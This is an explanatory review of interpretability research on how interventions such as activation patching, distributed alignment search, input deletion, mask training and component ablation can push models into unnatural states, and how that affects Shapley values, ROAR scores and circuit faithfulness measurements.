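# Out-of-distribution interventions in interpretability experiments, and how training objectives change their reliability

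## Changing a network's internal state, and what counts as out of distribution

Mechanistic interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces its history to work on small networks in the 1980s and earlier. Much of the field's evidence comes from interventions, in which a researcher runs a network on some text, changes one of the intermediate results, and looks at how the output changes. Observation alone provides weaker evidence, because a researcher can often train a small classifier, called a probe, to recover a fact from a network's intermediate results even though the network doesn't use that fact. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) distinguishes probes, which show that information is present, from interventions, which test whether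 the network uses it.

A changed intermediate result may be one that no real text would produce. The network still computes an output from it, but that output may reveal little about how the network normally works.

### Layers, positions and the residual stream

Most of these experiments use transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector at each position in the sequence then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, while the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network, works only on the current position (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025, gives the equations). Both parts add their output to the existing vector. *A Mathematical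 Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities.

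An activation, or internal state, is the vector a network computes at one site (a layer and position) while processing an input. The input and any intervention fully determine each activation, so *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats the network as a deterministic causal model.

The natural distribution is the distribution of states that the unedited model produces at a site across many real inputs. It probably fills very little of the available space. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) use the term "data-induced submanifold" for the set of states that some input can bring about. The more common term is "activation manifold", which means the curved, lower-dimensional region that researchers assume natural states lie on or near. An edited state outside the natural distribution is a divergent state, which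 some papers call "off-manifold".

The residual stream also has no preferred coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating it, and rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a concept to correspond to a single coordinate, so researchers look for directions and subspaces instead.

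### Four ways to edit a state

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the technique with the prompts "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", which it completes with "Paris". Suppose a researcher suspects that the layer 10 state at the landmark's name encodes which landmark it is. The researcher edits the run on the Colosseum sentence, called the base input, using values from the run on the Louvre sentence, called the source input. h_base and h_source denote the two states at this site, and ĥ denotes the edited state.

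Ablation replaces h_base with zeros, an average over a dataset, or noise. If "Rome" then disappears from the answer, something at the site mattered, but it is hard to tell what. The state may also encode that the sentence is in English and about a location, and zeroing removes all of this information at once.

Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, replaces all or part of the base state with its value from the source run. Whole-state patching copies everything, so ĥ = h_source. The experiment takes three runs, one on each unedited prompt and one with the copied state, as *PatchLens* (2026) describes for a similar pair of landmarks. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the site carries something that differs between the prompts. Whatever the prompts share stays constant, so the choice of source determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda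 note that patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would locate information about the prompt's language rather than the landmark. Patching requires no training. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) describes it as transferring only what the network computed at the site.

Subspace patching copies only a part. For a single direction v of length one, the edited state is

ĥ = h_base + [v · (h_source − h_base)] v

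The term in brackets is the difference between the two states along v. The edit moves the base state, which comes from the Colosseum sentence, by that amount along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) presents this as a natural generalisation of patching a whole component. The formula also extends to several perpendicular directions at once.

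Steering adds a fixed direction to the state and needs no source run: ĥ = h_base + αv, where v is the steering vector and α its strength. One way to get v is to average the states for many prompts about Paris and subtract the average for prompts about Rome. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) uses a patch of this mean-difference form. With α = 1, the edit is as large as the difference between the two averages, but the formula also allows α = 10, which makes the edit ten times as large.

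### Distributed alignment search

Subspace patching doesn't specify which subspace to patch. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds one by training. DAS starts from a hypothesis about the network, written as a small algorithm with named variables. Suppose the landmark prompts now end in either "the city of" or "the country of". The hypothesised algorithm has one variable for the landmark and another for the kind of answer, and uses both to look up the answer. The intervention site is the final position, where information about both should be available.

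1. Run the base input, "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the source input, "The Louvre is in the country of". Record h_base and h_source.
2. Apply a map z = A(h) to both states. Geiger and colleagues use a rotation; Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, allow any invertible matrix. The vector z is as long as h and divides into blocks, one for each variable and one for everything else. The researcher fixes the block sizes beforehand.
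3. Replace the landmark block of the base z with the landmark block of the source z, and map the result back: ĥ = A⁻¹[(I − D) A(h_base) + D A(h_source)]. Here I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix with ones in the landmark block and zeros elsewhere.
4. Put ĥ in the place of h_base and let the base run continue to its output.
5. Make the same swap in the hypothesised algorithm. Louvre plus city gives "Paris". This is the counterfactual label, and neither unedited run produces it, since the base answer is "Rome" and the source answer is "France".
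6. Compute the cross-entropy loss, −log p("Paris"), average it over many such pairs, and adjust A by gradient descent to reduce it. The model's weights stay frozen, so A is the only thing that changes.

The researcher then tries the trained map on new pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of patched runs whose output matches the counterfactual label. According to Wu and colleagues, an IIA of 100% would mean that the algorithm is a faithful explanation of the network's behaviour under the interventions performed. That last qualification is important because the loss in step 6 depends on ĥ only through the output. Two maps that make "Paris" equally probable get the same loss, even if one leaves ĥ in the middle of the natural cloud and the other puts it far outside.

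### From an effect to a mechanism

When an edit changes the output as the hypothesis predicted, researchers usually want to conclude that the network uses the hypothesized variable at the edited location. Liu and Chen observe that this conclusion assumes the model could plausibly be in the edited state. Grant and colleagues call this assumption fundamental to causal interventions and add that it often goes untested.

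The assumption is needed because the layers after the site produce an output for any vector, but in ordinary use they receive only natural states. Those layers may contain a unit that stays at zero for every natural state of a given kind but fires on ĥ and pushes the answer towards "Paris". Such a unit, direction or subcircuit is a hidden pathway. It could produce a perfect IIA even if it plays no part in how the model handles a sentence about the Louvre. If a real input puts the network into the edited state, a hidden pathway cannot explain the result, because the later layers perform the same computation on that input.

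Geiger and colleagues describe a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only when both are 1. Its first layer rotates the input pair by 20 degrees to give two hidden values, and the output is "true" when these sum to more than 1.8. The hypothesis is that one part of the hidden state stores the first input and another part stores the second. Suppose the base input is (0, 1), with hidden state (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input is (1, 1), with hidden state (0.60, 1.28). Copying the first hidden value from source to base gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the output is "false" although the hypothesis predicts "true". If we instead undo the rotation before the swap and restore it afterwards, the edited state is (0.60, 1.28) and the output is "true", as predicted. Swapping this way gives an IIA of 100%. The network has only four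 natural hidden states, one for each input pair, and (0.60, 0.94) is not one of them. Here the divergent state made a correct hypothesis look false, but such a state could also make a false hypothesis look correct, and that error is harder to notice because the experiment appears to have worked.

Some claims hold without the assumption. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, say that successful steering identifies a "control handle", which is a weaker finding than identifying an internal variable that the model computes with. Someone who only wants the handle need not care much whether ĥ is natural, at least on the inputs tested. Even a perfectly natural ĥ does not justify every stronger claim. Patching can show that a site is sufficient to shift the output, but Joshi and colleagues stress that this does not establish that the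 network needs the site or that no other site would work. Some divergence also does not affect the claim being made, because it lies in the behavioural null-space, the set of changes to a state that leave the output of the later computation unchanged.

### Four meanings of "out of distribution"

Papers on interventions use the phrase for at least four different things.

The input may be unusual. For example, if the landmark is deleted, the model receives "The is in". It still computes every activation from the input in the normal way, without edits, but it rarely receives inputs like this one.

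The state at one site may be unusual, which is divergence as defined above. The obvious way to cause this is to use a steering vector with a very large α. Grant and colleagues define divergence relative to the edit's target, so an edited state diverges if it lies outside the natural states of the class the edit was meant to produce. A state typical of Roman landmarks would therefore count as divergent if the edit was meant to produce a Parisian one.

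States that are each ordinary may also form an unusual combination across sites. Whole-state patching at the landmark's name inserts a state that the model computed, so a check at that site finds nothing wrong. But by layer 10 the state at the later word "in" may already contain information about the Colosseum. The patched run then has information about the Louvre at one position and about the Colosseum at another, and perhaps no sentence produces that pair. Tanyel and Ayvaz distinguish complete cuts from partial ones for this reason. Patching every position of a layer, for two inputs of equal length, gives exactly the output of the source run, and so does patching the last state before the output. When only one position is patched, the later layers still use the base run's states at all the others. A complete cut avoids the mismatch but doesn't show where in the layer the information lies.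 The same problem occurs inside a single layer. Liu and Chen construct pathways out of 128 neurons, each held within its natural range, so only the combination of values is unnatural and checking one neuron at a time cannot detect it.

Finally, "out of distribution" can refer to held-out transfer, meaning how well a learned intervention works on classes or data it was not trained on. Grant and colleagues use "OOD" in this sense when they train a DAS map on some classes of a synthetic task and apply it to the others. This is a property of the map, which could transfer well while producing divergent states, or produce natural-looking states on its training classes and fail on new ones.

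### Where a training objective enters

If an edit leads the network astray, one remedy is to train something differently, and there are three candidates.

One option is to train the model under study further. A researcher can train it so that an edit that used to be strange becomes routine, or so that it responds to swaps as a chosen algorithm would. The second approach is called interchange intervention training. Geiger and colleagues used the same kind of objective for DAS, but trained only the rotation. Retraining changes the model that the researcher set out to explain, so a finding about the retrained model may not hold for the original.

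One can change the objective used to learn the intervention while keeping the model frozen. Tanyel and Ayvaz sort these objectives by what they require of the intervention's effect. Cross-entropy DAS keeps rewarding larger effects, while a squared error can target an effect of a given size. A difference of class means or a linear probe uses only the states, with or without their labels, and not the effect. One can also add a term that depends on the edited state. For example, the counterfactual latent (CL) loss pulls that state towards natural states with the intended variable values.

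The third candidate is a separate model of activations. The most familiar example is a sparse autoencoder, which converts an activation a into a code with few active entries, then reconstructs a from that code. Joshi and colleagues write its objective as the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the absolute values in the code, where λ controls how strongly active entries are penalized. Liu and Chen mention a diffusion model that other researchers trained on activations and used to project steered states back towards natural ones. This approach leaves the network and its weights unchanged, but any error in the separate model carries into the experiment.

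### Why one might leave the distribution on purpose

A good intervention can leave the natural distribution, because the point of intervening is to separate things that occur together in the data. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a small example about inputs, and the same logic applies to internal states. A function takes two features and returns the first, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data the features are always equal, and are both 0 or both 1 with even odds. The second feature has no effect on the output. Yet if the analyst fixes x₂ = 1 and admits only cases that occur in the data, x₁ must also be 1, and the expected output rises from one half to one. Shapley values, a standard way of dividing credit among features, give the two features equal shares when computed this way. If the analyst instead sets x₂ and draws x₁ independently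 of it, the expected output stays at one half and x₂ correctly gets no credit. That calculation needs the function's value at (0, 1), a point that never occurs in the data. Grant and colleagues allow a similar exception for internal states, since a researcher may want to push a state along a supposedly null direction to test whether it is null.

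## Deleting parts of the input, and training models to expect the gaps

A feature-importance method scores each part of an input, usually a pixel or token, by how much it contributed to the model's output. Some methods use the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each part, and others hide parts and record the effect. The methods often disagree, and there is no list of correct scores to check them against, so researchers test them by deletion. They delete the parts with the highest scores, run the model on what remains, and measure how far its accuracy falls, which should be steeply if the scores are good.

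However, a drop in accuracy after deletion has two possible causes. If a grey patch covers the dog's head in a photograph and the classifier answers wrongly, the error may come from the missing head or from the patch making the picture unlike any in the training data.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. In each image from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. An image classifier that scored 76.68% on clean images scored 0.5% on these. They then trained classifiers of the same design from scratch on images altered in the same way, and those scored 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still held most of what a classifier needs, so missing information can't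 account for most of the original drop.

Their benchmark, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), applies this lesson to explanations. They tested 18 feature-importance methods on three datasets. For each method, they ranked the pixels in every training and test image, replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour, trained five new networks on the result and averaged their accuracy. The basic methods had seemed to work without retraining, but after retraining, plain gradients and integrated gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one) did no better than a random choice of pixels, and usually worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy gradient estimates, did far better than random.

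An artificial dataset from Hooker and colleagues shows both the appeal of retraining and the problem with it. Each example has sixteen inputs, which all share a noise term, but only the first four carry the signal that determines the label. Hooker and colleagues deleted the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would if the informative inputs had been deleted first. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the inputs were gone and only informative ones were left to delete.

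They took this as a point in favour of retraining, which is correct if the aim is to test which inputs carry information about the label. But the model in this experiment is a least-squares fit, which gives the twelve uninformative inputs nonzero weights because it can use them to subtract the shared noise from the other four. Deleting the twelve hurts the original model partly because it uses them, while the retrained model has learned to predict without them.

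ROAR therefore measures the accuracy of a new model, not the original. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the deleted inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy holds up, the result is harder to interpret. The deleted pixels may have been useless, or the new network may have learned to use other pixels that carry the same information. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) adds that the procedure takes a lot of computation and leaks the correct label. The explanations depend on the class, so the pattern of gaps can reveal the label during training.

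*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; latest version at a 2026 workshop) found a further weakness. Suppose the label equals the first of two independent coin flips, and an explanation marks the first or the second flip depending on the model under study. If every explanation is replaced with one that always marks the first flip, the new explanations contain no information about any model. They still get the best possible ROAR score, because a network retrained on the second flip alone predicts the label no better than chance.

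Something similar happens with real images. Song and colleagues blurred the importance maps of several methods before running ROAR. Blurring cannot add information about the model, but it lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the score, in 76 of 81 comparisons with one filter and 74 of 81 with another. ROAD, a variant meant to reduce leakage through the shape of the gaps, had the same bias (78 and 76 of 81). This is probably because deleting pixels according to a blurred map removes solid patches, which cannot be filled in from neighbouring pixels. On a dataset of bird photographs, retrained accuracy was 71% after deleting half the pixels at random, but 28% after deleting one random rectangle of the same area. This also casts some doubt on the original ranking, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two winning methods tended to remove whole objects. Song and colleagues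 do not want researchers to abandon ROAR, but they advise against ranking methods by it alone. Their experiments cover only images, and the bias may be different in text.

### Training the model on incomplete text

Instead of training a new model for every explanation, one can train a single model to handle gaps from the start. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, came to this idea by disputing the usual complaint that deletion leaves the cause of a drop ambiguous. They argue that the cause is clear for a particular trained model, because someone replaced the features and the model's output changed. They object instead to where the new output comes from.

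They imagine someone training BERT, an early language model, to classify single words as positive or negative. Deleting the word means replacing it with a special mask token, so every importance score depends on the model's output for a lone mask. The training data never contained a lone mask, so that output and the scores depend largely on the random starting weights and the training settings. People who read an explanation, however, expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

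Hase and colleagues' remedy, Counterfactual Training, includes every example in a training batch twice, once in full and once with only 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. Both copies have the same label. The remaining words may not determine that label, but a well-trained model should then make the best guess they allow. Across six text classification datasets, this training lowered accuracy on complete inputs by about 0.7 points on average and raised accuracy on inputs with random words missing by up to 22.9 points. Hase and colleagues interpret that gain as a sign that the gaps have become less out-of-distribution, but part of it may come from the model learning to guess from fragments.

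Before this training, the way of deleting words mattered a great deal. Hase and colleagues compared five methods, and the mask token and a setting that stops the model from attending to a word did the least damage. Replacing words with vectors of zeros cost up to 10 points more on one dataset. Filling the gaps with plausible words from another language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, so text that looks natural is no guarantee of a mild intervention. Counterfactual Training almost erased the differences among the four methods it was practical to train with. (Researchers face the same choice of replacement value when they remove internal components.)

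Counterfactual Training also changed the two explanation scores that Hase and colleagues used. Sufficiency is the model's confidence on the full input minus its confidence when only the selected words remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the loss of confidence after removing the selected words, so higher is better. They tried many random sets of words for each input and kept the set with the best score. On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the ordinary models had a sufficiency of −1.54 points, meaning that they were more confident about fragments than about the complete sentences. After Counterfactual Training, sufficiency was 15.38. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, comprehensiveness fell from 55.78 to 31.62. These worse scores are probably more accurate because, as Hase and colleagues explain, unfamiliar fragments make it easier to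 find some set of words that pushes the model's confidence to an extreme.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 16 classification datasets, then checked whether the training had worked. In each batch, they left half the examples complete and masked a random share of the tokens, from 0 to 100%, in the other half. Pretraining had taught RoBERTa to handle masks only at rates of about 15%, and ordinary fine-tuning tends to erase even that ability. With every token masked, models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than always guessing the most common class, while the mask-trained models matched that baseline. Accuracy on complete inputs did not fall. Training took up to about twice as many passes through the data, and on two synthetic tasks the larger model sometimes failed to converge.

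To check whether masked inputs were out of distribution, a statistical test compared the model's internal states on masked test inputs with its states on randomly masked validation inputs. The test was run separately for each explanation method, because the tokens an explanation selects for masking differ from a random selection. Only the mask-trained models passed consistently, though a few datasets failed when every token was masked. A pass means that the test found no evidence that the inputs were out of distribution, which does not prove that they were in distribution. The result also applies only to what is normal for the mask-trained model, since a sentence full of masks is still unusual text.

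With this model, they could run the deletion test with little compute. They masked the most important tokens, recalculated the importance scores on what remained, masked some more, and compared the fall in accuracy with that from masking random tokens. Recalculation matters when two words carry the same information, because the second becomes important only after the first is masked. Their score is 0 for an explanation no better than random and 100 for one that immediately brings accuracy down to the fully masked level. On SST2, a dataset of film-review sentences, plain gradients scored 40.4, compared with 26.1 in an earlier study that used a recursive version of ROAR. Masking one token at a time scored 171.3, and a search for the most damaging order scored 187.3. Scores can exceed 100 because these methods can mask the evidence for the right answer while leaving the words that favour the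 wrong one.

The last two methods have an advantage because they use the same masks as the test, and the search directly optimises the test's score. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar did not measure the same explanations on ordinary models, because the test would be invalid there. They base their claim that mask training makes explanations more faithful on theory and on the comparison with ROAR, which they call imperfect.

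Unlike ROAR, this approach tests the model that produced the explanations. If the mask-trained model is deployed, the explanations describe the system in use. But someone who wants to understand an existing model still gets explanations of a different one, which may treat missing words very differently even if its accuracy is only slightly lower.

### Deletion tests on current language models

Most current language models are trained to predict the next token and have not learned to interpret masks. Researchers still score explanations of these models by deleting parts of the input. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports that its method scored best in all 40 such tests across two datasets and two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B. Both types of test rely on the assumption that removing important inputs should make the original output less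 likely, and neither involves retraining the model.

The strength of such wins as evidence depends on how the words are removed. *ICE* (2026) compared deleting words with replacing them by retrieved text and concluded that the choice affects the measured faithfulness of an explanation. Replacement makes the input less strange, but the new words may preserve some of the information they were meant to remove, which would make an explanation look worse than it is. With GPT-2 in Hindi, however, replacement gave the higher score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that comparisons can also be unfair because two explanation methods can remove different amounts of information in the same test, so it corrects each score for the loss one would expect.

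*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises a problem that natural-looking replacements would not solve. A large model may answer mostly from what it learned in training rather than from the input. If someone deletes the sentence that places the Colosseum in Rome, the model may still answer "Rome". In the test, this would count against an explanation that highlighted the sentence, perhaps rightly. Odd text can also trigger behaviour unrelated to the missing words, such as a refusal to answer.

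The company Guide Labs has moved mask training into pretraining. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model trained to restore text with anywhere from 0 to 100% of its tokens masked at random. The model learns that a mask means missing information. Madsen and colleagues require, as a formal condition of faithfulness, that an explanation use only the kinds of intervention that the training covered.

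They do not quite meet the condition in practice. To score a token, they use integrated gradients along a straight line from the mask's vector to the token's vector. Both endpoints occurred in training, but the blends between them, which correspond to no token, did not. As for performance, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The model also contains a module that routes its predictions through human-understandable concepts, so this figure does not measure the performance lost to masking alone.

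### The dispute over Shapley values

Training a model on gaps gives it an answer for inputs with missing features. Without such training, an analyst has to fill the gaps with something, and the best-known argument about how to do so concerns Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its players. Applied to a model with n features, the credit for feature i is

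φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. Put simply, one reveals the features in every possible order and averages how much the output changes when feature i appears.

A model needs all its inputs, so v(S) has to average over values for the missing ones. The off-manifold version draws those values from the data regardless of the known features, while the on-manifold version draws them only from data points that match the known features.

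The function from the previous section, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ with x₂ always a copy of x₁, shows the difference in numbers. For the input (1, 1), both versions agree on three values. The average output is 0.5 when nothing is known, and it is 1 when x₁ is known, with or without x₂. They disagree when only x₂ is known, where v is 0.5 off-manifold and 1 on-manifold. The credit for the copy is then

- off-manifold: ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0
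- on-manifold: ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

The first feature gets the rest of the 0.5 total, which is 0.5 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. An imperfect copy also gets on-manifold credit. If x₂ matched x₁ only 90% of the time, it would still get 0.2.

Janzing and colleagues regard the on-manifold answer as a mistake about causes. They distinguish the features of a person or object in the world from the numbers fed into the program. However the real features are related, an analyst can set one input number and leave the others alone, and the off-manifold average is exactly the effect of that intervention. In their view, SHAP, the popular software for Shapley values, was right by accident. Its creators had proposed the on-manifold average and used the off-manifold average as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to stop people from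 changing SHAP to match the on-manifold average more closely.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend the on-manifold version. Their central observation is that many different functions agree on all the real data, and off-manifold values can differ wildly among them. Here are three that all return x₁ whenever the features are equal, with the credit for each feature at the input (1, 1):

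| Function | Off-manifold credit (x₁, x₂) | On-manifold credit (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| x₂ | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂) | 5.5, −5 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The third function returns 11 at (1, 0) and −10 at (0, 1). Training would not penalise these outputs, because neither point occurs in the data. An explanation of a neural network based on off-manifold inputs may mostly describe accidental behaviour like this.

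The second row matters for detecting discrimination. If x₁ is a person's sex and x₂ is a perfect proxy for it, a developer could switch from the first function to the second and reduce the off-manifold credit for sex to zero without changing any decisions. Frye and colleagues did this to a network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000, by fine-tuning it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one on 98.5% of the data, but its off-manifold credit for sex was zero. The on-manifold values were similar for both networks.

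They also built a test case with a known answer. In a dataset of 20 features, outliers are the points whose first five features break a correlation that holds everywhere else. A detector found these outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should give those five features the most credit. Off-manifold values failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when noise was lowest and for two-thirds when it was highest. On-manifold values failed far less often. The off-manifold calculation had created new outliers by combining parts of different data points.

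On-manifold values still cannot reveal a network's mechanism, because, as the table shows, they are the same for a model that reads x₁ and a model that reads x₂. In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features and found that the on-manifold values for a single fixed model matched the gains in accuracy from adding each feature. That is good evidence that the values measure how well a feature predicts the label, which is also what ROAR measures. On-manifold values are also harder to use with complex data, because they require learning the distribution of the missing features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that this adds a second model whose validity needs checking.

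*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position, using the causal relationships between features in the world to calculate a feature's total effect and split it into a direct part and a part that works through other features. This can separate a copy from its original, but only if the analyst knows which feature causes which.

Janzing and colleagues have the stronger argument about what a network computes, provided that the network's behaviour at the unnatural points is more than an accident of training. Mask training does not establish this for the original network, because it can change what the network computes. A model trained on the two-feature data with random masks will sometimes see x₂ = 1 with x₁ hidden, and to predict well it has to answer 1. The masked test then gives each feature a credit of 0.25, which matches the on-manifold answer. That credit is correct for the new model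 because it has learned to use x₂, the copy that the original ignored.

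## Removing a component, and the choice of replacement value

A model trained with masks has a standard input that means "no information here", but it has no equivalent value for the output of an internal component. When a researcher removes an attention head, the later layers still receive a vector in place of its output, so the researcher has to choose one.

### One attention head under five ablations

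Many comparisons of these choices use the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", a model should answer "John", the name that appears only once. GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, does this well. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 of those heads, a small subnetwork that performs the task. At the last position, Name Mover heads attend to an earlier name and copy it towards the output. S-Inhibition heads keep the Name Movers from copying the repeated name.

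Here is what the later layers receive if someone ablates a Name Mover that attends to "John":

| Ablation | Replacement for the head's output | Natural at this site? | Consistent with the rest of the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Rarely | Partly: it adds no wrong name, but the head's usual average is missing |
| Mean | The head's average output over many prompts | Often not | Mostly: it favours no single name |
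| Gaussian noise | Whatever the head computes from a noisy version of a word | Rarely | Unclear: the noise reaches every other head that reads the word |
| Resample | The head's output on another prompt | Yes | No: it promotes a name from the other prompt |
| Optimal | A constant trained to disturb the model's output as little as possible | Not necessarily | As far as a constant can be |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting the head's output into an average over reference prompts and a deviation specific to the current prompt. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation, which in this case mostly encodes "John". The average may still be unlike the head's output for any single name, because it blends the outputs for many names.

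Resampling avoids odd vectors because the head produced the replacement on another prompt. But the replacement conflicts with the other heads, which still carry information about Mary and John. Researchers can reduce this conflict by taking the replacement from a prompt with the same wording but different names, a variant called counterfactual ablation.

Before choosing a replacement value, experimenters have to make sure that their code replaces the right component. In GPT-2 small, a matrix mixes the outputs of the twelve heads in a layer before the model adds them to the residual stream. Code that zeroes one twelfth of the numbers after this mixing, as if they belonged to one head, removes a little of every head's output. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared this mistake with the correct version on a copying task. The two sets of head effects were almost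 uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

### Noise compared with a different word

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds Gaussian noise to the initial vectors of the key words, at three times the usual spread of such vectors. The other replaces the key words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". They then ran the model on the corrupted prompt, restored one component's activation from the clean run, and measured how much of the original answer came back. Every state not downstream of the restored component comes from the corrupted prompt, so unnatural states can be almost anywhere in the network.

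They first tested recall of facts in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, restoring a window of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 under noise, but the peak was hardly visible with replaced words. Earlier researchers had taken this peak as evidence that the middle layers retrieve facts. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced words.

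Some of this gap may not be due to unnatural states. "The Colosseum" still indicates that the subject is a landmark, whereas heavy noise can also remove that information, leaving more for the restored layers to recover.

Zhang and Nanda found more direct evidence in the IOI task. When they corrupted the second mention of the repeated name in 500 prompts, the two methods identified different heads. Under noise, a first-layer head known to help with the task appeared to hurt it. The Name Movers gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name on clean prompts, but under noise they gave 0.26 to the correct name and 0.21 to the other one. Zhang and Nanda take this as a sign that noise disrupts the heads, but removing only the information about which name was repeated would also be expected to produce a nearly even split.

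Zhang and Nanda's next test is harder to explain that way. They restored the S-Inhibition heads, which supply the Name Movers with that information. On a scale where 1 means full recovery, performance returned to 1.04 after word replacement but only to 0.49 after noise. The noise had apparently damaged something else the Name Movers depend on. They call their evidence tentative, and on some arithmetic tasks word replacement produced the sharper peak. They recommend replacing words wherever the two prompts can be aligned token by token.

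### One circuit, many scores

To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains, which is called the circuit's faithfulness. For IOI, they usually take the score for "John" minus the score for "Mary" in the ablated model, as a percentage of the same difference in the full model. Wang and colleagues reported 87%.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) recalculated this figure with small changes to the method. Wang and colleagues had mean-ablated whole heads and treated a head as part of the circuit only at certain token positions. Miller and colleagues also tried using resampled values, ablating individual connections between components, and ignoring token positions. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation,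 although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which ablated individual connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%, so the circuit typically preferred "John" more strongly than the full model did. The number of prompts used to calculate the mean also affected the score.

Another of their cases shows how a natural replacement can give the later layers wrong information. The task is to name which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the entire model gave about 33% accuracy, which is chance, while resampling gave 0%. The resampled values always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, so resampling removed the right answer and also supplied a wrong one.

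Ablation methods can also disagree without either being wrong. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection in it carries only the position of each character. Resampling preserves that information because the positions are the same in every prompt, while zero ablation destroys it, so the connection belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. Similarly, an IOI circuit tested with zero ablation has to include the components that indicate a name should come next, but mean ablation preserves this information without them. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method is part of the definition of the task.

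Later work has found the same sensitivity. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored the 26-head IOI circuit at 95.6% with mean ablation, 64.4% with resampling and 90.6% with optimised constants. They also checked whether the circuit makes the same mistakes as GPT-2 small:

| Ablation outside the circuit | Faithfulness | Agreement where the model is right | Agreement where the model is wrong |
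|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 95.6% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resample | 64.4% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Optimal | 90.6% | 100.0% | 10.0% |

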